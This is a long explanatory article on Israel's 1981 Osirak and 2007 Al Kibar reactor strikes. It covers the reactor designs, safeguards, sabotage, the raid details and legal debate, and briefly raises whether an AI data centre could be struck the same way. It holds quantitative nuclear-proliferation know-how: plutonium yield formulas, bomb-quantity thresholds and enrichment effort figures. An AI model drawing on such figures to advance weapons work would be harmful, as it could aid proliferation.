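# The strikes on the Osirak reactor (1981) and the Al Kibar reactor (2007), and whether one AI training cluster could be struck in the same way

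## What were the two strikes, and why does destroying a reactor matter?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq was preparing to start up. On 6 September 2007 they destroyed another reactor, at Al Kibar on the Euphrates in eastern Syria, which Bashar al-Assad's government had been building in secret. Both were counterproliferation strikes, which are military attacks meant to stop or delay another state's acquisition of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Israel's aim was limited to destroying one building in each country. It attacked almost nothing else and did not seek a wider war or the fall of either government. Neither Iraq nor Syria responded with force at the time.

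| | Osirak, Iraq | Al Kibar, Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 June 1981 | 6 September 2007 |
| Reactor type | Light-water research reactor, 40 megawatts, running on highly enriched uranium | Gas-cooled graphite reactor, running on natural uranium; about 25 megawatts of heat if it matched its North Korean model |
| Supplier | France | North Korea, according to US intelligence |
| Stage of construction | Weeks or months from start-up, no fuel in the core | Nearly complete, no fuel in the core |
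| Safeguards status | Open to international inspectors | Secret; Syria never declared it |
| Publicity | Israel announced the raid the next day | Israel kept silent until 2018; the US went public in April 2008 |
| Military response | None | None |
| Later programme | A secret and much larger weapons effort | Syria hid the evidence and is not known to have rebuilt |

Most of the facts about Osirak were public in 1981, but those about Al Kibar came out over nineteen years. Seven months after the raid, the White House announced in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that Syria had been building a covert reactor able to produce plutonium, and that North Korea had assisted Syria's nuclear work. The Washington Times (2008) reported that US officials had waited that long partly to avoid goading Syria into retaliation. According to *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a facility profile by the non-profit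 Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), US officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence that North Korea had helped to construct it. They were less sure that Syria meant it for weapons, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has since established that the building was a reactor. Its inspectors visited Syria in August 2026, after Assad's fall. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported the agency's finding that the former authorities had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. The agency's chief called the reactor near-complete and capable of making weapons material, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*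 (2026).

### The two routes to a bomb

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are made from natural uranium, which is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, variants of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself.

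The enrichment route raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Bomb designers prefer a share above 90 per cent, according to the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Operators usually use gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium compound so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift outward. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators connect hundreds or thousands together.

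The plutonium route uses the uranium-238 instead. Inside a running reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus can absorb a neutron and become uranium-239, which turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste, until a chemical plant separates it in a process called reprocessing.

A reactor is a bottleneck on the plutonium route because a state has no other practical way to make plutonium in bomb quantities. Even a state with uranium, a fuel factory and a finished reprocessing plant has nothing to reprocess without a reactor. Reactors also take years to build, and Iraq and Syria both depended on a foreign supplier. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq and Syria each had "one main chokepoint facility", so Israel could cause a delay by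 destroying only one plant. He contrasts them with Iran, where an attacker would probably have needed to hit six facilities. A reprocessing plant is also a bottleneck, and Holdren considers its technology more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

Bombing a reactor does not affect a country's ability to enrich uranium for a bomb. Holdren gives figures for the scale of an enrichment effort. Making one kilogram of 93 per cent uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and about 202 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. An implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the core, needs about 25 kilograms of this uranium, or about 5,000 units. A modern Western centrifuge delivers some 50 units a year, so a hundred of them could produce enough in a year while drawing less than 100 kilowatts on average. Iran's oldest centrifuges deliver one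 unit a year or less, so the same work would take five or six thousand of them. Even that many machines can be split between several sites, and they don't need to be near a reactor.

### How much plutonium a reactor makes

For a reactor of the Al Kibar type, a short formula gives the yearly output. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, applies it to gas-cooled graphite reactors making weapons-grade plutonium:

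**plutonium per year (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009**

P is the reactor's thermal power in megawatts, which counts its heat and not its electricity. C is the capacity factor, roughly the fraction of the year that the reactor spends at full power. The last number is the plutonium produced per megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat kept up for one day), which is 0.9 gram, written in kilograms. It is close to a gram because splitting about a gram of uranium releases one megawatt-day of heat, and this kind of reactor makes nearly one new plutonium atom for every atom split.

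Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak, quoted in Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*, round the figure to one gram per megawatt per day. Their example is the first reactor at Hanford, the American wartime plutonium plant, which ran at 250 megawatts and made about a hundred kilograms a year. For a reactor of that power running without interruption, Albright's 0.9 gram gives 82 kilograms a year and a full gram gives 91, so the rule is good enough for estimates of this kind.

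The 0.9 figure holds only at low burn-up, meaning the operator removes the fuel after extracting relatively little energy from it. Albright puts the limit for weapons-grade plutonium at about 800 to 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne of fuel. Fuel left in longer builds up more of the heavier plutonium isotopes that weapon designers do not want, and some of its plutonium splits. Below the limit, the figure can still vary by up to 10 per cent.

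North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, the apparent model for Al Kibar, produces about 25 megawatts of heat. At a capacity factor of 80 per cent, which Albright thinks is probably the highest it could reach, the formula gives 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 60 per cent, close to the historical average for commercial reactors of this family, it gives 4.9 kilograms. Actual production can be much lower. Eight years at 80 per cent would have yielded 53 kilograms at Yongbyon, but Albright's best estimate for the plutonium in the fuel that North Korea unloaded in 1994 was 25 kilograms, plus or minus 8.

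The usual measure is the IAEA's "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A 25-megawatt reactor would need about 15 months at the higher capacity factor, or 20 at the lower, to make 8 kilograms of plutonium.

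The figure allows for losses in processing, so a bomb can contain less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as a minimum and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, says that advanced programmes can build a bomb with 3.5 kilograms. These lower figures explain how NTI can estimate that Al Kibar could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, when the formula gives less than one significant quantity.

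This arithmetic does not apply to Osirak, because its fuel was 93 per cent uranium-235 and contained very little uranium-238 that could become plutonium. Iraq would have had to place other uranium in the reactor to make much plutonium. The fuel itself was also a possible bomb material. France had delivered about 12.5 kilograms by 1980, and the contract reportedly allowed no more than 24 kilograms in Iraq at once, just under the IAEA's threshold.

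### Safeguards

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and facilities. Moore describes the aim as inspecting often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Under the IAEA's current rules, a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

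Iraq and Syria had both joined the treaty. Osirak was under safeguards, so inspectors could enter it, and in 1981 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no violation. Fuhrmann notes that many policy makers and analysts therefore saw the Israeli raid as an indictment of the whole non-proliferation system. Syria had one small research centre under inspection and told the agency nothing about Al Kibar. According to VOA, the US government broadcaster, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA in 2008, said that Syria was obliged to report even the planning of such a plant. Syria was therefore already in breach of its obligations when Israel destroyed the reactor.

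Inspection can deter a government through the risk of early detection, but it cannot physically stop one. North Korea showed how weak that deterrent can be. In 1993 it gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the treaty permits, then suspended its withdrawal just before it took effect. The following year, Albright recounts, it emptied its reactor so fast that the IAEA could no longer select the fuel rods it needed to check for past diversion. Israel had no such precedent in 1981, but it similarly feared that inspectors would raise an alarm too late for anyone to act.

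### Fuelling as a deadline

Bombing a reactor is far more dangerous once it is running. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, but once the chain reaction starts, the core accumulates fission products, the highly radioactive fragments of split atoms. An explosion could scatter them over the surrounding area. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to strike before start-up. Operators load the fuel shortly before then, so the expected loading date serves as a deadline.

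Israel gave this reasoning to the Security Council at once, in the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). Israel said it had learned of two dates for the reactor's start-up, early July and early September. It said that after start-up the reactor would have been "hot", and no Israeli government could have contemplated bombing it, because the fallout would have harmed tens of thousands of people in Baghdad.

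Both the start-up dates Israel gave and the danger of bombing the reactor after start-up are open to doubt. French technicians who worked on the reactor later said that start-up was due only at the end of 1981. Warren Donnelly of the US Congressional Research Service concluded that conventional bombs on the operating reactor would very probably not have caused lethal exposures in Baghdad, though people at the site might have received some radiation. Herbert Goldstein of Columbia University also expected lethal contamination only close to the reactor. If they were right, Israel had more time than it said. It may still have faced a political deadline, since few governments would want to answer for even a small release of radiation near a capital city. Iran had the same worry in September 1980, when its aircraft attacked the site but spared the reactor dome for fear that Iraq had already fuelled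 it.

The strike on Al Kibar also came before the reactor was fuelled. US officials said that no nuclear material had yet entered it. Later inspections found uranium fuel rods that may have been meant for the reactor. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* (2026) gives the IAEA's figure as 55 tons, slightly more than the 48 tonnes in the Yongbyon core.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

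An attacker who keeps to this deadline strikes long before any bomb exists. If Al Kibar had started up the day after the raid, it would have needed more than a year to produce 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium in used fuel into weapon components takes another one to three months, assuming the necessary plants are already built and tested. Nobody had found such plants in Syria. Even if a bomb needed only 4 kilograms, the total time would still have been at least eight months.

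Both raids were preventive strikes, meaning attacks on a danger expected later. A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy who is about to attack. Writers often mix up the terms, and the Country Studies history of Iraq calls the 1981 raid pre-emptive. The difference matters legally because the case for striking first in self-defence is strongest when an attack is imminent. In the 1981 UN Security Council debate, one delegate argued that Israel faced no imminent attack and had therefore committed aggression. The Council unanimously condemned the raid.

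Israel argued that if it waited until an attack was imminent, it would be too late to act. Its government wrote that once Osirak was running, Israel would have had to watch passively while Iraq made bombs. The disagreement is over whether a closing opportunity to act can justify a strike when no attack is imminent. If it can, almost any reactor in a hostile country becomes a lawful target shortly before start-up, even one open to inspectors. Otherwise, a threatened state has to rely on inspection, diplomacy and deterrence. Israel took the first position and made it policy, pledging that "under no circumstances" would it let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. This policy is called the Begin Doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the raid.

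Legality aside, people cite the two strikes as evidence on two practical questions, which apply equally to other targets concentrated on one site, including a large AI data centre. The first is whether limiting the attack to a narrow target prevented a war. Governments have not assumed that it would. Indira Gandhi approved an Indian attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks that war would possibly, and perhaps probably, have followed. George W. Bush declined Israel's request that the United States bomb Al Kibar because he expected "severe blowback".

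Of the two strikes, Osirak is the one whose success in stopping a weapon is disputed. Israel claims that the raid set Iraq back at least ten years, but *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reports that it may have had the opposite effect. Iraq's failure to retaliate doesn't settle the question, since a government can leave a raid unanswered and still turn to enrichment.

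## What did Israel destroy at Osirak, and what did it leave standing?

Iraq had owned a small Soviet research reactor since 1968. Around the end of 1974 it began talks with France about a gas-cooled graphite reactor, the type that Syria later chose for Al Kibar. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that this reactor could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would not sell it, but in 1975 agreed to supply a version of Osiris, a reactor near Paris built for testing how materials stand up to radiation.

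### What France and Italy supplied

The French name Osirak combines Osiris, the name of the reactor's design, with Iraq. The Iraqis called the reactor Tammuz 1, after the month in which the Ba'ath Party took power, and called a much smaller reactor in the adjoining building Tammuz 2. Both stood at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, 17 kilometres south-east of Baghdad. Osirak was a pool reactor, so its core sat under about six metres of ordinary water, which cooled the fuel and left it visible from above. The Osiris design could reach 70 megawatts, but Reiter notes that a heavy-water attachment would have limited the Iraqi reactor to 40.

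The sale reportedly cost Iraq $300 million and included 72 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, to be sent in six deliveries. Only the first arrived, in the summer of 1980. France had tried to replace this bomb-grade fuel with Caramel, a new fuel enriched to about 7 per cent that could not form the core of a weapon. Iraq refused, and France kept to the contract, largely because Caramel was not yet on the market.

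Italy sold Iraq the laboratories. They included a radiochemistry laboratory, a fuel fabrication line, a small pilot plant for reprocessing, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms where operators handle radioactive material by remote control. Iraq had also bought about 100 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, from Portugal. It would have been able to carry out most steps of the plutonium route at Tuwaitha on a small scale.

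But Iraq could not do whatever it wanted at Tuwaitha. The reactor depended on French fuel, IAEA inspectors checked the site, and Iraq had agreed to let French technicians stay until 1989. About 150 French and Italian technicians worked there in June 1981, according to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981).

### Did Iraq want a bomb?

Israel's government considered the reactor's research purpose a disguise. In its statement announcing the raid, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, it said the reactor was designed to produce Hiroshima-size atomic bombs from enriched uranium or plutonium, and that Israel would be the target.

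Begin tried to prove this with an inaccurate quotation. At a press conference on 9 June 1981, he said the Baghdad newspaper al-Thawra had written that Iraq meant to use the reactor "against the Zionist enemy". American translators could not find the sentence in the issue he named. They found an editorial in another Baghdad paper that called the reactor a grave danger for Israel, but it was reporting what Israelis had said. Israel's Foreign Ministry then told its diplomats to stop using the quotation. The documents are in *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), the record of hearings the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held that June.

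There was better evidence that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb. Reiter quotes Saddam, then vice-president, describing the purchase from France in September 1975 as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though that account comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability some former colleagues and weapons inspectors dispute. Even so, the evidence of Saddam's intent is strong, but Israel has a weaker case that he could have got a bomb from this reactor.

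### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

In *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), Hans Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, described the most productive way to irradiate extra uranium in Osirak. Operators would remove the reflector elements, which bounce neutrons back into the core, and place 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium among the fuel. They would then surround the core with more uranium. After some weeks, they would move the irradiated elements to the hot cells for reprocessing.

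The highest estimate of the yield came from Roger Richter, an American nuclear engineer who resigned as an IAEA inspector on 16 June 1981 to testify to the Senate. According to Reiter, the governments involved expected much less: Iraq about 2 kilograms a year, France about 4 and Israel about 8.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Richter | 17–24 kg | Most the reactor could produce |
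| Gruemm, IAEA | 8–16 kg (one or two significant quantities) | Best arrangement, using several loads of fuel a year |
| US State Department | 5–10 kg | A deliberately high case: 300 days at full power and no detection |
| Donnelly, Congressional Research Service | 6–10 kg, with 20 kg as an unlikely maximum | Reactor run only to make plutonium |
| Donnelly, Congressional Research Service | About 1 kg | Normal research use |
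| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg, or up to 10 kg with a uranium blanket | Building the blanket unnoticed judged difficult |

A rough calculation gives the middle of this range. Each uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. One must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going, and the water and metal in the reactor absorb many of the others. Donnelly assumed that one neutron was left over for every two nuclei split, so each kilogram of uranium split would yield about half a kilogram of plutonium. A 40-megawatt reactor splits roughly 40 grams of uranium a day, or 12 kilograms over 300 days at full power, which would yield 6 kilograms of plutonium. At 70 megawatts, it would yield about 10 kilograms.

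Richter's figures are hard to reach this way. Even if Osirak had run at 40 megawatts every day of the year, it would have had to make more than one plutonium atom for every atom split to produce 17 kilograms of plutonium. Graphite reactors of the Yongbyon type make fewer than that.

The fuel supply set a tighter limit on plutonium production. Donnelly assumed that operators would replace fuel once it had used up 30 per cent of its uranium-235. On that assumption, the first French delivery could have produced less than 2 kilograms of plutonium, and all 72 kilograms of fuel in the contract could have produced about 10. To reach the larger yearly totals, Iraq would have had to ask France for several fresh cores a year, far more than research required. Gruemm thought France would probably have cut off the supply at once.

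The uranium in the reactor's fuel offered a more direct route to a bomb, because it would have needed no irradiation or reprocessing. Albert Carnesale of Harvard told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq could have turned such uranium into weapons very quickly. Donnelly doubted that Iraq could have diverted enough of it. France said it would make the fresh fuel radioactive before handing it over, so that anyone extracting the uranium would have to work by remote control.

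### Would anyone have noticed?

Richter asked the senators to imagine themselves as inspectors preparing to visit Tuwaitha. They would need Iraq's approval, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had gone there. They would have to give several weeks' notice, and once on site they could check only material that Iraq or its suppliers had declared. The Italian laboratories were outside safeguards as long as Iraq said they held no nuclear material, and so was the yellowcake until Iraq purified it. With visits about four months apart, Iraq could irradiate uranium between them and remove it from the reactor within days. The Christian Science Monitor's *No more safeguards?* quoted him as calling safeguards "totally incapable of detecting the production of plutonium" in Baghdad.

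The IAEA rejected this. Its director general, Sigvard Eklund, had already reported that inspectors had found no violation, and in July he said that the inspections had no deficiencies. Gruemm pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq, but this was a weak objection because Iraq had been accepting only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors.

Gruemm had a better answer on the frequency of visits. He said two or three a year were enough for a site with half a significant quantity of uranium and no working reactor. Once France had delivered more than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the agency intended to inspect every two weeks. After start-up, once the fuel was highly radioactive, it might have inspected somewhat less often and relied on tamper-proof cameras between visits. The State Department added that the safeguards agreement allowed up to 50 man-days of inspection a year at each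 French-supplied reactor, including some unannounced visits. But the IAEA and Iraq were still negotiating the detailed arrangements when Israel attacked, so Richter's critics were answering his account of existing inspections with plans for future ones.

The physical signs of cheating would have been hard to hide under either regime. Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the senators that the added uranium could give off up to a tenth as much heat as the core. Visitors would very probably see the cooling system needed to remove that heat. The State Department's high case required 150 to 200 uranium elements a year, which would be intensely radioactive after use. Reiter estimates that a single bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of rods in and out of the pool.

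French technicians would have been beside that pool. Anthony Fainberg, another Brookhaven physicist, argued that the hundreds of foreign staff made secret production impossible, and that the site held barely enough fuel for one bomb. He concluded in *Osirak and international security* (1981) that the raid had not made Israel safer and had weakened safeguards. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who examined the damaged reactor in December 1982, said it would have taken decades to collect enough plutonium for a weapon. He also maintained that Iraq's whole programme before 1981 was peaceful, which is hard to reconcile with what Saddam had said about it.

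Outsiders could not have known about all of these restraints. At the hearings, Senator Paul Sarbanes complained that people were defending the reactor by citing a Franco-Iraqi agreement that had been secret until that month. He said a secret agreement could not have reassured Israel or anyone else. Kouts expected inspectors to notice a diversion, but he agreed that a programme like Iraq's should raise suspicions about its purpose.

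The physicist Yuval Ne'eman made another Israeli argument, that safeguards worked well as long as a state respected them, but that the state was free to leave the treaty openly. Gruemm conceded that detection was not enough and that a state also had to fear the consequences. But if Iraq had expelled the inspectors and the French, it would have had only the fuel already in the country. On Donnelly's assumptions, even the contract's maximum of 24 kilograms of fuel would have yielded only about 3 kilograms of plutonium. The greater danger would have been using the uranium directly in a weapon, which did not require Osirak to run.

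### Sabotage, killings and an Iranian raid

The air strike came at the end of seven years of diplomatic, overt and covert Israeli efforts to stop the Iraqi project, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2004). Israeli diplomats pressed France, Italy and the United States but failed to get a promise that work would end.

On 6 April 1979, saboteurs blew up the first set of core structures for the reactors in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on France's Mediterranean coast, shortly before they were due to leave for Iraq. Reiter attributes the explosion to Israeli agents. It delayed the project but did not end it. It also led France to tighten its control by adding a clause that required French personnel to supervise the reactor for ten years.

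On 14 June 1980 someone killed Yahya El Mashad, an Egyptian engineer with a leading post in the Iraqi programme, in his Paris hotel room. Two Iraqi engineers later fell ill and died on trips to Switzerland and France, reportedly of poisoning. Suppliers' offices were bombed, and technicians received threatening letters. Many writers blame Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, for all of this, but Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible for the deaths. The deaths frightened the scientists enough that Saddam handed out cash bonuses and cars to keep up morale.

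Iran was the first to attack the site from the air. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, four Iranian F-4 Phantoms flew towards Baghdad. Two bombed a power station and two dropped twelve bombs on Tuwaitha. The pilots spared the reactor and aimed at the laboratories and control building. The raid set the work back by about three months. French and Italian technicians left, and some came back in February 1981 to make repairs.

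The Iranian raid also interrupted safeguards, because Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the site was unsafe. When they returned in January 1981, they worked at night under a wartime blackout, in some rooms by flashlight, and found all the fuel in place. But Iraq had shown that it could use the war as a reason to delay an inspection, and Gruemm's schedule of fortnightly visits depended on Iraq not doing so.

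### The decision in Jerusalem

Israel's intelligence chiefs disagreed about how much time was left. Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, had publicly urged Iran to bomb the reactor, but he opposed an Israeli strike. He thought Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon and wanted to keep looking for a non-military solution. Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. Yitzhak Hofi, the director of Mossad, reportedly told him in October 1980 that sabotage and assassination could not stop the programme and only an air strike would.

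Donnelly's paper for Congress helps explain the gap between these estimates. He thought Iraq might have had one sophisticated device within two years, but only if it ran the reactor purely for plutonium, escaped detection, had its reprocessing equipment ready and had already designed and built the rest of the bomb. He guessed that the reactor would need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium in normal research use. Iraq could have met Begin's estimate only if nearly everything had gone right. Sagi's estimate was closer to what most of the technical evidence supported, but even his would have been too short if inspectors and French staff had done their work.

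The ministers argued mainly about the political damage a raid would do. Opponents, among them Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, feared it would harm the new peace with Egypt and relations with France. Begin and Ariel Sharon expected less damage. In October 1980 the cabinet approved the attack by ten votes to six. The vote seems to have approved it only in principle, without setting a date, because in Kroeger's account most ministers first learned of the operation at five in the afternoon on the day of the raid.

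Israel bombed the reactor about three weeks before a close general election. Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, accused Begin of doing it to win votes. Begin denied this, and his Likud party finished one seat ahead. Ford lists domestic political gain as one of the raid's two main purposes, alongside slowing Iraq's programme. But the cabinet had voted for the raid eight months earlier, when no election was imminent, so the campaign can explain the timing better than the decision to attack.

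### The raid

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight F-16s took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai, each carrying two 2,000-pound bombs. Six F-15s escorted them to protect against Iraqi fighters. They flew low over Jordan and Saudi Arabia, where the pilots posed over the radio as lost Saudis and then as Jordanians. King Hussein of Jordan saw the aircraft from his yacht in the Gulf of Aqaba and guessed where they were going, but his warning never reached Baghdad. At Tuwaitha, the anti-aircraft crews had reportedly switched off their radars half an hour before the attack and gone to eat.

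About 20 kilometres from the reactor, the F-16s climbed to 2,100 metres and dived at it one after another. The bombs had delayed fuses so they would break through the dome before exploding. At least eight of the sixteen bombs hit the dome. The attack lasted less than two minutes, and Israel lost no aircraft.

Ten Iraqi soldiers and Damien Chaussepied, a French engineer in his mid-twenties, died in the strike. Israel said it had picked a Sunday because the foreign experts would be away, and most of them did have the day off. Israel later agreed to compensate Chaussepied's family.

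### What survived at Tuwaitha

IAEA inspectors returned on 18 June but could not enter the reactor building until Iraq had cleared the unexploded bombs. Two inspectors, one French and one Soviet, made a full check on 15–17 November. Most of this inventory is based on their findings, which Gruemm published.

| Item | After the raid |
|---|---|
| Osirak (Tammuz 1) | Severely damaged; never ran |
| Tammuz 2, in the adjoining building | Not hit |
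| Soviet research reactor | Still there, with all its fuel |
| French fuel, about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | All 39 assemblies present |
| Stores of natural and depleted uranium | In their original condition |
| Yellowcake | Still in store, outside safeguards |
| Iraqi scientists and engineers | None among the reported dead |

Israel destroyed the reactor, which might have made plutonium, but the French fuel mattered most, and it survived. It was Iraq's only sizeable stock of bomb-grade material, about half of a significant quantity, and Iraq later planned to use it in a weapon. One assembly was in a rack in the reactor hall and the other 38 were in the pool of Tammuz 2. A British diplomatic telegram from Baghdad in December 1981, summarised in *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), also reported that the inspectors had found the radioactive material intact, in an underground cellar.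 Ten months passed between the January and November inspections, so for much of 1981 nobody outside Iraq could confirm where the fuel was.

The Italian laboratories had lost most of their value for a weapons effort because, in Gruemm's view, Iraq had no other reactor that could have supplied them with plutonium. But parts of Osirak were still usable. Reiter writes that Iraq later planned to use the heat exchangers, pumps and generators in a secret reactor of its own.

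The bombs did not reduce Iraq's expertise either. Reiter estimates that the nuclear programme had about 400 scientists before the attack. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition, but Saddam brought him back to work in September 1981. Unlike the earlier killings of people such as El Mashad, the air strike targeted equipment, so the people who knew how to use it could start on something else.

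### The Begin Doctrine

Israel had said nothing about its part in the sabotage and killings, but it announced the air raid the next day. This gave up deniability, which lets a government avoid admitting an attack or its target. Iraq could no longer pretend that nothing had happened, although it still did not hit back. The announcement also started a public quarrel with the IAEA. Eklund told his board that "it is the Agency's safeguards regime which has been attacked". The introduction to the Wilson Center's archive copy of his statement, *Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre, 7 June 1981* (1981), describes an Israeli publicity campaign and a counter-campaign by IAEA officials.

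Begin used the attention to commit his successors as well as himself. At his press conference on 9 June, he said that Saddam would have had three to five bombs within two to four years, and compared the danger to a second Holocaust. He repeated the pledge now called the Begin Doctrine, and six days later he told American television viewers that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". The Security Council's condemnation did not change that position. Ehud Olmert's government applied the doctrine in 2007 when it bombed the reactor in Syria, but it did not announce the strike.

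## What did Israel destroy at Al Kibar, and why only the reactor?

The reactor at Al Kibar was the type Iraq had asked France for in the 1970s and failed to get. This type runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs neither an enrichment plant nor a foreign supplier of enriched fuel. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that it can sustain a chain reaction only if something slows the neutrons down while absorbing very few of them. The ordinary water used in Osirak would absorb too many. Very pure graphite absorbs few enough, and carbon dioxide pumped through channels in it carries off the heat. British engineers used this design at Calder Hall in the 1950s, and North Korea followed it at Yongbyon.

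US officials presented their evidence to reporters in April 2008. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript, describes a steel-lined vessel of reinforced concrete, with vertical tubes in the top for control rods and refuelling. The vessel was surrounded by shielded rooms for heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for used fuel. No power lines left the building, so Syria cannot have meant it to supply electricity. The officials thought it less suited to research than facilities Syria already had, and could see no use for it except making plutonium.

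The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has since said much the same about the design, calling it "very efficient in the production of fissile material" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). He would not say what Syria had wanted the material for, and told a press conference that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

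### How Syria hid it

American analysts had seen the building in satellite pictures before they knew what it was. It stood in a desert canyon, behind a bank of earth. After finishing the reactor hall, the builders added a light roof and thin outer walls, which turned an outline much like that of the Yongbyon reactor into a plain box. A considerable part of the building was underground, as was the high-voltage equipment, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Pipes brought cooling water up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, so the site needed no cooling tower.

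Few Syrians knew about the project either. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), drawing on the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, describes how Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman ran it. Suleiman worked outside the regular defence establishment and distrusted electronic communications, so he sent orders on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes carried by motorcycle couriers. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said staff went to the site for specific tasks and learned nothing outside their own fields.

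### How much plutonium could it have made?

The formula for reactors of this type multiplies thermal power by days at full power and by 0.0009. For 25 megawatts and 300 days, it gives:

**25 × 300 × 0.0009 = 6.75 kg of plutonium a year**

This estimate is generous, because running for 300 days a year is a capacity factor of 82 per cent, slightly above the highest that Albright thought Yongbyon could reach.

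CIA director Michael Hayden told reporters in April 2008 that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for "one or two weapons" a year, about the same as Yongbyon. Lewis, in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, notes that the CIA credited Yongbyon with about 6 kilograms a year and calls "or two" a stretch. To make two bombs from 6.75 kilograms of plutonium, Syria would have needed a design that used less than 3.4 kilograms, which is about what the most advanced programmes can manage. One bomb a year is a more realistic maximum for a beginner.

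Jeffrey Lewis also doubted that the two reactors were the same size. In Arms Control Wonk's *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), he counted 56 openings in the top of the Syrian reactor, compared with 97 at Yongbyon. He cubed this ratio, about 60 per cent, to compare the cores' volumes and concluded that Al Kibar might have made only about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year. But the number of openings grows with the area of the core's top, not with its diameter. If the spacing was the same in both reactors, 60 per cent of the openings means about 77 per cent of the diameter and 46 per cent of the volume, which would give 2 to 3 kilograms a year.

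The photographs may have misled Lewis. Some of the blog's readers suspected that they showed an unfinished reactor. By 2011 the IAEA had studied the photographs and satellite images of the ruin. It estimated that the core had 79 openings serving 843 fuel channels, and that the reactor's power was 25 megawatts or higher, depending on how well heat passed from the fuel to the coolant. It also found that the pumps at the river could have cooled a reactor of that power. The IAEA's findings therefore support Hayden's comparison with Yongbyon better than Lewis's estimate.

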